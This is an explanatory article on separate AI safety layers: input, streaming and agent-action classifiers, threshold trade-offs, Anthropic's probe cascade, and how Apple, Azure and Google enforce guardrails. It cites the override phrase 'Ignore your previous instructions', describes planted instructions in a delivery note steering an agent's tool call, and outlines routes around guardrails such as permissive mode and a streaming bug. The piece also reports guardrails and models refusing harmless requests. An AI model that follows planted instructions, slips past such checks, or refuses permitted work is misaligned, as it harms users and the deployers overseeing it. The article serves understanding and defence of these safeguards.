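# Requiring every company that deploys an AI model to use the same separate safety component

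## What a separate safety layer is, and what it means to require one

A separate safety layer is software outside an AI model that checks what people send to the model, what the model writes back, or what actions it takes on other systems. Vendors often call it a "guardrail". Whoever runs the layer can add, replace or remove it without retraining the model. Many such layers rely on a classifier, a program (usually a smaller AI model) that scores how likely a text or action is to belong to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon.

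Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so most companies that want one in a product build on a model that someone else trained. Each company must then decide whether to run a safety layer, which one, and how strictly to set it. Requiring them all to use the same component would take away some or all of those decisions. Whether such a rule could work depends first on who can switch the layer off.

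### One request, and who controls each step

Suppose a parcel company puts a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks it where her package is. The customer is the user. She controls only the wording of her message, but that is enough for many attacks on these systems.

The parcel company is the deployer, a third party that builds a product on a model it did not train. Its program receives the message first, adds instructions for the model and perhaps the delivery record, and passes the result on. Mondaq's legal commentary *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists other decisions such a company makes: where the chatbot appears, whether customers must log in to reach it, which subjects it invites customers to raise, what account data it can read, whether it may take actions, and which questions go to a person.

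The deployer can also have text checked before it reaches the model. *Implementing safety guardrails for applications using Amazon SageMaker*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an app that first sends the customer's text to a checking service called Bedrock Guardrails. If the service intervenes, the app shows a prepared message instead of sending the request to the model. If the text passes, the app sends it to the model, submits the model's answer to the same service, and shows the customer the answer only if it passes too.

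The host is the organisation whose servers or operating system run models for others. Here the host is AWS, and one of the models it offers is Llama 3. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, in this case Meta. Meta determined how the model tends to behave long before the customer typed anything, and it plays no part in the exchange. With Gemini, Google is both developer and host.

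In the tutorial, both checks are lines in the deployer's own program, separate from the line that calls the model. A deployer could delete them and still have a working assistant, or could get them wrong by accident. The sample code itself appears to contain a mistake. It labels the model's answer as input when submitting it for the second check, although the service has separate filters for prompts and responses. AWS warns that the code is a simplified demonstration, but people copy code from demonstrations into their own programs.

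Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, adds another kind of company to the chain, the "model adapter", which retrains an existing model for a narrower purpose. It also notes that one company often fills several roles. The organisation warns that some responsibilities can go unmet because these actors differ in incentives, awareness and control.

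The EU's AI Act divides the same chain differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A parcel company that builds its assistant on Google's model and runs it under its own brand is therefore a provider. The Act's term for a provider that integrates a model into a system is "downstream provider". Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the company can be both provider and deployer. If it instead buys a finished assistant that a software firm sells under the firm's own name, it is normally only a deployer. The law firm Freshfields adds that the deployer's role covers organisations that use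 AI systems, not general-purpose models as such.

The July 2026 amendment did not change the definitions of "provider" and "deployer", as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. It added to the definition of "safety component", which now says that a component has a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A filter against bomb-making instructions might fit that wording but a filter against swearing probably would not, so the legal term does not mean the same thing as "safety layer". Below, "deployer" still means any third party that builds on a model it did not train, whatever the Act would call it.

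### Safety inside the model and safety around it

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. They have people rate the model's answers and train it to give answers like the ones rated highly. They attack it with known tricks and train it to resist them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters", which are the numbers (also called weights) that determine what the model produces. The parcel company gets this protection without doing anything. When AWS asked Llama 3 how to hack into someone's computer, the model refused without a filter.

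Skilled attackers can get past training of this kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put their success rate at about half when they had ten tries against major models released up to July 2025. A separate layer gives the system another chance to stop a request that the model would have answered, and it helps to the extent that the two fail on different requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but adds that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

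Anyone who can replace a safety layer without retraining the model can also remove it that way. The parcel company could remove its filter by deleting a few lines of code, whereas undoing a trained refusal takes some technical skill.

That contrast shrinks when a developer releases a model with open weights, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. The deployer is then its own host, so no outside party can insert a check between the app and the model. The trained-in safety is also easier to remove. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a technique meant to suppress dangerous knowledge in a model. The developer cannot recall the copies or ensure that anyone installs a correction.

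A developer can publish a filter alongside a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama Guard, a language model that labels a prompt or answer safe or unsafe and names the category violated. Partnership on AI recommends tools of this kind but concedes that it is hard to ensure that users of an open model follow the guidance that comes with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the documentation of open-weight releases and found little reporting of technical safeguards, and no mention of training designed to resist tampering for any of the models it analysed.

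### How the layer errs

A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the layer flags, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through. Engineers can make the layer's threshold stricter, which reduces misses but adds false positives. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for outside apps that call Gemini, lists four options for each category of content: block nothing, block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, block content with a medium or high probability, or block content with a low probability or above.

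When harmful requests are rare, most of the messages that even an accurate layer stops will be harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parcel company handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. If its layer wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless messages and misses 10 percent of the harmful ones, it stops 9 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones. Instead of refusing flagged requests, the system can use a fallback, which sends them to a less capable model, so a wrongly flagged customer gets a weaker answer rather than none.

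Thresholds can also measure different things. The Gemini interface rates the probability that content is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may find the second more severe. On Google's cloud platform, the default method considers both probability and severity, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Two deployers could therefore use Google's filters with the same family of models and block different content. A requirement to use "the same component" would mean little unless it also fixed the settings, because a deployer could otherwise comply by installing the filter and leaving it off.

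### Why a deployer might go without

Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a deployer who never changes the settings gets none of them. Google's reason is that the model's trained behaviour covers most uses and that some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, stay on regardless. A deployer without the adjustable filters may therefore be following the supplier's advice rather than being careless. Some products also have a good reason for looser settings, such as Google's example of video game dialogue.

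Cost and delay both discourage extra checks. Each check requires more computation, and a customer whose question and answer are both checked has to wait for both checks. AWS's heaviest arrangement uses one safety model for inputs and a different one for outputs. AWS suggests it for organisations that have high security requirements and for which cost and delay are not primary concerns, which would describe few parcel companies.

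Strict filters can also drive customers away, which gives deployers a motive to loosen them. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posting as RandomGuy complained that safety settings nobody could turn off made Gemini "quite useless" for writing that needed stronger words. One anonymous complaint illustrates the motive but isn't evidence of how common it is. Still, a deployer will hear from people its filter wrongly refuses, while someone harmed by what the filter misses may never have been a customer.

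Lack of knowledge probably explains some of the rest. Partnership on AI says that companies further down the chain get little documentation or guidance. Even a deployer who installs a filter may misjudge what it covers. Llama Guard 3, for example, supports eight languages, and Polish is not one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have only limited access to information about what deployers test and monitor. This makes it hard to establish how many deployers go without a layer.

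Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed decisions, from deliberate misuse. Requiring a safety layer can considerably reduce reckless use, because a company that left one out through carelessness will usually comply once it has to. The requirement does much less to stop someone who wants a model for a harmful purpose, because that person will not install a filter voluntarily and, if the model's weights are open, can leave it out without anyone's permission.

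### Four ways to make the layer compulsory

The strongest way to require a safety layer is technical. The host routes every request through the layer, so no deployer can bypass it. Google's guide for app builders, *Understand and configure safety settings*, describes protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that apply to all prompts and responses and that no app can modify or disable. At least part of this seems to sit outside the model, since the Gemini interface has a separate error code for inputs that it blocks as prohibited content. Apple also imposes guardrails on outside apps that use its models. This method doesn't work for deployers who run downloaded weights, because they have no host.

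A developer or host can instead require the layer by contract and cut off deployers who break the terms. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists both content filtering and clear terms of use, with stated enforcement policies, among the baseline practices for companies that offer their most advanced models through a hosted service. But terms that forbid harmful uses require less of a deployer than terms that require a particular filter. If the terms only forbid harmful uses, a parcel company with no filter doesn't break them until someone uses its assistant for a forbidden purpose. Partnership on AI's earlier paper on the open-model value chain warns that, for open-weight models, even a licence that prohibits harmful uses may be difficult to enforce.

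A statute also binds companies that never signed anything with the developer, including those that run open weights on their own machines. It can also bind the supplier of the safety component. American cable television had such a rule, called "common reliance". A firm that supplied a security component to outsiders had to rely on the same component in its own products. A statute does not by itself put the safety component into anyone's program, so someone has to check that it is there.

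Finally, liability does not require any particular component. Courts make deployers pay for the harm their products do, and a deployer may conclude that going without a safety layer costs more than running one. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy full-price tickets and claim a bereavement refund later, although the airline had no such policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ruled for Moffatt, as Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* recounts. By 2026 courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for false information their chatbots made up, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

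This may not push deployers far towards a safety layer. A classifier that looks for hate speech or weapon instructions would have let through Air Canada's polite but false answer. A filter for abusive language might have caught the chatbot of the parcel firm DPD, which swore when a customer asked it to in January 2024. The same filter would not have flagged Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, for remarks about its "mother" that apparently came from scripts people had written years earlier. Liability also depends on a claimant who knows about the harm and can trace it to the deployer. Moffatt could do both because the chatbot had made a promise and the airline had refused to honour it, but someone injured by a stranger who had a model's help may be unable to do either.

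Whether a common layer is worth requiring depends on the answers to three questions. Can anyone make unwilling companies use it, and check that they are running it? What have other sectors, from cable television to payment cards, learned from making many firms rely on one security component? How much does the layer hurt the people who use the model, through wrong refusals, delay and lost capability? These harms are easier to see in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the same model exists with and without its safety layer.

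## How the layer checks requests, answers and actions

The layer checks requests, answers and actions. Each check uses a classifier or a simpler rule to produce a verdict, which the surrounding program then acts on or ignores.

### Checking the request

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, is a typical input classifier. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the deployer's program fills in a template with a list of hazard categories, the conversation so far and an instruction to assess only the last message. The classifier returns a verdict and the codes of any violated categories. In an example on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, it returns "unsafe" and S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons, for the question "how do I make a bomb?"

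Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Microsoft's catalogue page for the previous version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, says that the probability of the first token serves as the "unsafe" score, and that a deployer can apply a threshold to this score.

Other input classifiers are narrower. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small model that looks for attempts to override the deployer's instructions. In Meta's example, a message beginning "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000 and a benign one scores 0.001. The classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer messages and scanning the pieces in parallel.

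An input check can stop a harmful request before the main model runs. But it has to predict the model's answer, so it might block a request that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering inputs reduced safety violations more than filtering outputs did, but also caused more refusals. A check on the request alone also can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer starts describing a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

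### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Most chat products show an answer as the model writes it. A classifier that waits for the complete answer may flag harmful text after the customer has read it. The deployer could hold the answer back until the check finishes, but then the customer has to wait with nothing to read. A streaming classifier avoids both problems by scoring the answer again after each token.

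This is harder because the opening of an answer is often ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues note that "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A streaming classifier can therefore stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or detect a harmful one only after the customer has seen the harmful part.

The classifier HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer if a single token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row both score at least 0.70. Suppose the scores run 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.75, 0.72. The answer continues past the 0.80 because the scores on either side are below 0.70, and it stops at the 0.72 because the score before it is 0.75. The single-token threshold is meant to catch harmful answers only a few words long, which would end before a long run of high scores could build up.

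A streaming classifier can also learn to judge the question instead of the answer. This happened with HaloGuard 2.0. In its first set of training examples, only 2.2 percent of the unsafe answers contained any safe text before the harm began, so the classifier could do well in training while ignoring the answer. When Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9 percent of the pairs right. They then trained it on 106,043 more answers, half of them safe, and averaged the old and new versions, which cut false positives by 38 percent. An output classifier with the original flaw adds little to an input classifier, since both react to the question, and it will flag a model's refusal of a harmful request as readily as a harmful answer.

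### Checking what an agent does

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as a search engine or a delivery database. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured instruction that the deployer's program carries out. The layer can inspect the call before the program runs it.

Suppose the parcel assistant can change delivery addresses. A call that sends a package to 12 Mill Lane is harmful if the customer doesn't own the package, or if the model took the instruction from text that a thief had planted in a delivery note. The call contains nothing that resembles hate speech or a weapon recipe, so to detect the harm, the check needs the identity of the person asking and a record of what happened earlier in the conversation.

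Most of the classifiers above cover little of this. Llama Guard 4's only category for tools is the abuse of programs that run code, and HaloGuard 2.0 checks tool calls only if they appear as text in the answer. *UniGuard* (2026) compares such general classifiers with a separate kind, such as AgentDoG, that examines an agent's whole sequence of steps, including what the tools returned. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a safeguard to select the policies relevant to an agent's case before applying them. According to SecurityWeek, Meta's LlamaFirewall coordinates several guard models and looks for planted instructions, insecure code and risky interactions between plug-ins.

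An ordinary rule may protect the parcel company better than any of these. It would block an address change unless the logged-in customer owns the package. Only the deployer knows who owns which package, so a common component from Meta or Google could not contain that rule. A requirement to install one would therefore leave some of the most useful checks on actions to each deployer.

### What happens after a flag

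HaloGuard 2.0 only produces a signal. The application can then stop the answer, replace the rest with safe text, or let the answer finish and send it to a person for review. OpenAI likewise lets deployers decide how, "if at all", to use its classifier's verdicts, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A rule that only required companies to run a classifier would let them ignore its verdicts.

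Blocking a request is the simplest response, but the most annoying one when the classifier is wrong. Falling back to another model is gentler. Claude Fable 5 hands certain flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, who can then rephrase the question or complain. Fable's developer, Anthropic, had first planned to weaken answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling anyone, but dropped the secrecy after a day of protest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

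Logging records the exchange without interrupting it. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks this way, in parallel with the conversation, so that the user doesn't wait and the company can still intervene. This suits patterns of abuse that build up over weeks, but it is too late to stop a single dangerous answer that the user has already copied.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores ten messages. The six harmless ones score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.75, and the four harmful ones score 0.40, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.97. The operator can choose where to start flagging:

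| Flag scores of at least | False positives (of 6 harmless) | Misses (of 4 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold classifies all ten messages correctly, because one harmless message scores 0.75 and one harmful message scores 0.40. Only a better classifier could score the harmful message above the harmless one. Moving the threshold only shifts the errors between people whose harmless messages are flagged and people affected by harmful messages that are missed.

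In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 11 percent of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless ones. A company serving Thai and German customers would therefore get a more permissive filter than one serving English-speaking customers, even though both used the same component.

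Developers often set a limit on false positives and accept the misses that result. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried combinations of thresholds for Anthropic's input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits. One limit allowed refusals of multi-turn requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. An earlier prototype, built mainly to catch attacks, refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

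### Fixed hazard lists and written policies

Llama Guard 4 uses 14 categories. Thirteen come from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added the one on code. The categories range from violent crimes and child exploitation to defamation, elections and "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. A bank's assistant is meant to give financial advice, so the bank would have to remove that last category or the filter would block the advice.

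Meta says that deployers can edit the category descriptions in the template. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares guard models, lists Llama Guard 4 as not supporting custom categories, whereas *OwlSight* (2026) added one through Meta's template. Both are probably right in a sense. The template accepts any text, but Meta trained the classifier on its own 14 categories, so it may not apply an added one well.

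OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, takes a written policy from the deployer along with the text to check, instead of using a list of its own. The model reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. The parcel company could write that customers may ask how to pack lithium batteries but not how to conceal them from inspectors, and could edit the policy if it proved too strict. A conventional classifier learns its policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled, so changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining.

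That flexibility reduces accuracy and takes more time. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model got 46.3 percent of cases right, which means it got at least one policy wrong in more than half of them. OpenAI's much bigger general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. The models have particular trouble with complicated policies. On *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models must find the relevant rules and work out how they depend on one another, the larger model's score fell from 65.3 at the lowest of three levels to 27.2 at the highest.

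Reasoning also takes computing power, up to 16 percent of all computation in some of OpenAI's product launches. To reduce this, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out text on subjects such as biology and runs the reasoning model only on that text.

Some newer classifiers combine the two approaches. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a built-in list of more than 80 types of risk, which an operator can narrow, widen or replace while the system is running. According to *Opir* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B has a quick mode and a slower reasoning mode for custom policies. Such classifiers would suit a regulator because an amended policy could take effect without retraining. But each deployer could also easily weaken the filter by editing a few sentences, unless the rule prescribes the policy as well as the model.

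### Anthropic's two designs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a written policy too, but use it during training. The "constitution" lists permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests about subjects on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these examples, adds ordinary harmless conversations, and trains smaller language models on the result. In the 2025 design, one classifier scored the request and another scored the answer token by token.

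A classifier that checks only the answer can't tell whether "Yes, but use twice as much" is harmless or alarming, because that depends on the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the growing answer together with the request. It needed about 50 percent more computation than the earlier pair, so the researchers looked for ways to use it less.

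The first design was a cascade in which a small classifier screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10 percent, to a larger classifier. A flag from the small classifier led to another check, not a refusal, so more false alarms were acceptable. The small classifier still accounted for about 77 percent of the computation because it ran on every exchange.

The researchers addressed this with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. It usually uses these only to produce the next token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. In symbols, p = σ(w · a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

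The probe uses activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe's training labels cover whole exchanges, so a simple training method would teach it to treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as suspicious. To avoid this, the researchers gave most weight to the parts of an exchange where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a flag.

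In the final design the probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes on the suspicious ones to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores can be negative, and higher scores indicate harm. If a chemistry student's question scores +2 on the probe and −3 on the classifier, the combined score is −0.25. That is below a threshold of zero, so the student gets her answer. Combining the probe and classifier works better than using either alone because they make fairly different mistakes.

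Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in December 2025. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe would have flagged about 5,500 for the second stage, and the system would have refused about 50. The system would therefore have allowed more than 99 percent of the flagged exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1 percent to the computation.

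### Why the cheapest check is hard to share

A classifier that works only on text can guard any model that produces text. Llama Guard 4, for example, can check an answer whether it came from Llama, Gemini or a person. A probe's weights, by contrast, match the activations of one network and would produce meaningless scores on another model, because its activations are different. *PGuard* (2026) compares its own guard, which draws on the protected model, with four earlier designs that do the same, each built on a different model.

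Rebuilding a probe for a new model need not take much work. Anthropic trained its probe on about a quarter of the examples it already had for its classifiers, and it could reuse them for the next model. Access is the bigger obstacle, because a deployer that rents a model through a hosted service receives text, not activations, and so does an outside firm that sells safety software. Only someone running the model can attach a probe. Anyone could do this with an open-weight model, but only the developer or a host with sufficient access could do it with Claude or Gemini.

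Small text classifiers narrow the difference in computation between classifiers and probes. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters, and Lenin and colleagues report that it matches the best classifiers that wait for a complete answer, which are five to ten times its size. By the same rough count, it still needs about 1.6 billion operations per token, thousands of times as many as a probe.

One compromise would let each host build its own probe and require all hosts to use the same text classifier for the second stage. But the second stage examines only the exchanges that the probe flags. With Anthropic's proportions, that would be about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and a host could reduce that share by tuning its probe to flag fewer. Anyone enforcing such a rule would have to test the probes as well.

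### What exactly a rule could make common

The least demanding rule would standardise only the interface, the format in which an app sends text to a safety layer and gets a verdict. The documentation page *Llama Guard*, from the software organisation Mozilla.ai, describes a wrapper of this kind, part of a tool that gives different guard models a similar interface. Companies could then swap one layer for another without rewriting their apps, but a layer that returned "safe" for every input would also comply with the rule.

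A common list of hazards would define what every layer must look for, but companies could still apply it differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a taxonomy "does not specify a decision boundary". For example, two companies can both ban cyber crime and disagree about whether the ban covers a lesson on how a known virus spread. A useful list would need examples of what the layer should block and what it should let through, including work in journalism, medicine and security.

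A regulator could instead set a minimum test score and let companies meet it however they liked, including with a probe. The test would have to limit false positives as well as misses, or a company could pass by blocking everything. It would also need varied examples, including short harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues found that stopping rules which wait for a long run of high scores do well on benchmarks where the harmful answers are long, but can't catch a harmful answer of three words. These failures barely affect average scores because short harmful answers are rare in most tests. The requirement would also have to cover the settings in daily use, since companies can adjust filters such as Google's.

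The strictest rule would require every company to use the same classifier, version, policy and thresholds. A regulator would then have only one component to examine, but in practice the rule would exclude probes, except among companies that all use the same model. Mistakes in a deployer's own code could also still let harmful text through. When Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for beating a prototype of its classifiers, one participant seemed to have succeeded completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a bug in the surrounding software had kept sending the answer for up to 128 more tokens.

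## How hosts make the layer unavoidable

A host can keep deployers from deleting the safety layer by running it on its own servers, between their programs and the model. Deployers then write none of the code that calls the classifier, so they can't make the kind of mistake that AWS's tutorial seems to contain.

Even when every request to a model must pass through a safety layer, someone has to decide how strict the layer is and whether it stays on. Apple decides for the apps that use its models, with one large exception. Microsoft lets customers loosen its filters but rarely lets them turn the filters off. AWS leaves the decision to the customer's own head office.

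### Apple: one set of guardrails for every app

Apple's Foundation Models framework, introduced in 2025 with iOS 26, lets outside apps use the language model built into Apple's operating systems. The model runs on the user's phone or computer, so the operating system is the host. By default, the framework applies Apple's guardrails to everything an app sends. According to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a volunteer's summary of an Apple presentation, the guardrails screen the app's standing instructions, the user's prompt, tool calls and the model's answer.

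When the guardrails flag something, the app gets an error instead of an answer. According to WWDC Notes, apps can ignore the error if the user hadn't asked for anything, but should otherwise show the user some explanation. The app maker may not be able to explain much. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Apple's Ziqiao Chen said the error meant the prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content" and suggested removing any sensitive words, or adding detail if the prompt was short.

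Apple writes the policy and doesn't give app makers a range of strictness settings like the four Google offers for Gemini. They can only choose a permissive mode, called "permissive content transformations", for tasks such as summarising text. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer told developers that they could use this mode "to turn the guardrails off" when summarising news articles, but added that it isn't appropriate for every app and that the model may still refuse. App makers can select the mode in a line of code, without asking for approval.

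The permissive mode only works for plain text. Many apps need structured output, in which the model fills in fixed fields, such as a name and a date of birth, that the app can turn into buttons or cards. Apple calls this guided generation, and the default guardrails stay on for it even in permissive mode. Because the guardrails are on by default, developers are unlikely to leave them out by accident, but a determined developer could presumably avoid them fairly easily by using the permissive mode to request plain text in a fixed format and having the app's own code sort it into fields.

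### What app makers report

The limit to plain text also causes trouble for honest developers. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a snooker app whose guardrails block the question "Tell me about Judd Trump". They classify the request about the professional snooker player, or its answer, as potentially sensitive or unsafe. In permissive mode, the app gets a factual answer in plain text, but the error returns when it requests the structured output it needs to display a player card. The developer wondered whether the model could return only the player's ID number and leave the app to fill in the name. That might not help, since the user's question would still contain "Trump".

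The surname seems the most likely cause. During testing of iOS 26, a developer in the thread about restrictive guardrails found that the guardrails blocked a question about the capital of France but not the same question about the fictional Gondor or Westeros. The developer guessed that real country names triggered a filter for political topics. In the next test version, both kinds of question worked.

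A more serious complaint comes from the makers of one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open social media and asks them to talk through their reasons. Many of its users struggle with their mental health, according to *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*. The app therefore uses Apple's model to check whether the user appears to be in deep distress and, if so, shows a banner with crisis support. The guardrails often interrupt this check before the app gets an answer, so it can't show the banner. It could show one after every guardrail error, but a violent joke can trigger the same error as a despairing message. The makers asked Apple for more specific errors.

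Apple can also change the guardrails after an app is on sale. An App Store developer writes in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that customers began complaining around the release of iOS 26.5, and that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier were now causing guardrail errors. The person who replied recommended filing a report but did not say whether anything had changed. In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework*, a June 2026 presentation, Apple said that it had adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and was improving them further in iOS 27. Both accounts can be true, because an adjustment that reduces false positives overall can increase them for one kind of text. This developer learned of the errors from customers, while a company that runs its own filter can test a new version before releasing it.

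None of these posts shows how often the guardrails err. One developer, testing a camping assistant on an early version, reported errors on more than half of prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent. That is one person's count for one app, and developers whose requests go through have little reason to post. Apple's engineer acknowledged the false positives and apologised for "all the headaches". The error rate may vary by country, since the engineer said the user's language and region settings influence the guardrails.

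Some of the blocked requests have nothing to do with the guardrails. The developer of a health app reports in a thread titled *Foundation Models* that a test version of iOS 27 refused every request to summarise users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data. The same requests had worked on iOS 26. They returned a model-refusal error rather than the guardrail error, and the permissive mode made no difference. Another app maker's reply seemed to confirm the problem, but it begins "You could reply with:", so a chatbot probably drafted it.

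Apple rebuilt the on-device model for iOS 27, and a change in its training would explain such refusals. If that is the cause, replacing the guardrails with a better filter would not help the health app. Anyone who counted complaints about blocked requests would also blame the separate layer for the model's own refusals.

### Apple's own features, and other companies' models

It isn't clear whether Apple's own features pass through the same guardrails. Apps can also use a larger model on Apple's servers, through Private Cloud Compute, and Apple says that this model is "the very same one" that powers many of its own AI features. One developer reports that this model also returns guardrail errors on harmless requests to analyse songs, and that identical requests sometimes fail and sometimes succeed. Apple also has a single set of usage terms for Siri, its other AI features and capabilities that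 its models power. But services can share a model and terms without sharing a filter, and Google filters the same family of models differently on different services.

The answer would matter to outside developers. One developer says summaries in a news app failed whenever an article mentioned a death. If Apple's own summaries failed the same way, Apple would have a strong reason to fix the guardrails.

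Apple's guardrails cover only its own models. With iOS 27, Apple opened the framework to other companies' models, and it says that Anthropic and Google are publishing packages that connect their models to it. Apps can also use the framework to run open models on the user's device. An app that uses Claude through the framework sends its requests directly to Anthropic, so it depends on Anthropic's safeguards instead of Apple's. A frustrated app maker can switch models with little work, because most of the app's code stays the same. But if another company hosts the new model, the app maker will typically pay for each token and will have to send users' text to that company.

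Apple has added contractual terms to the technical control. Its developer agreement requires apps that use the framework to have "reasonable guardrails", according to *Apple's Updated Developer Agreement Sets New Rules for On-Device AI*, but Apple has not published a detailed standard for what is reasonable. Apple also offers a command-line tool for its models. The tool's legal notice, which a developer quotes in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, bars programs from using the models "except as expressly permitted". The developer was trying to comply but was unsure whether an ordinary app could rely on the tool.

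### Azure: on by default, off only with approval

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, sells access to models developed by a separate company, OpenAI. Microsoft runs its own classifiers alongside the models and sets the default policy, which blocks prompts and answers of medium or high severity for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Microsoft also checks prompts for attempts to override the model's instructions, and answers for protected text and code.

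Every customer can adjust the severity threshold separately for prompts and answers. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a strict setting that blocks content of low severity and above, and a lenient one that blocks only high-severity content. Microsoft's overview of its guardrails labels the low threshold "Least restrictive", although it blocks the most, so a deployer who trusted the label would set the filter the wrong way round.

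Customers also don't need approval to switch off the check for prompts that try to override the model's instructions. A related check scans documents, such as the thief's delivery note, for planted instructions. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, from November 2024, lists this check as on by default, but the later guide lists it as off. If Microsoft applied the new default to existing customers, an app that relied on the old one could have lost the protection without anyone at the deployer deciding to remove it.

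Companies need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filters for the four main categories, or to use a setting that labels harmful content without blocking it. Microsoft currently accepts applications only from customers and partners that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and applicants must meet further requirements. Most small companies probably don't qualify, and they may have no way to become eligible. The November 2024 guide and the later one both said that it was not possible to become a managed customer "at this time".

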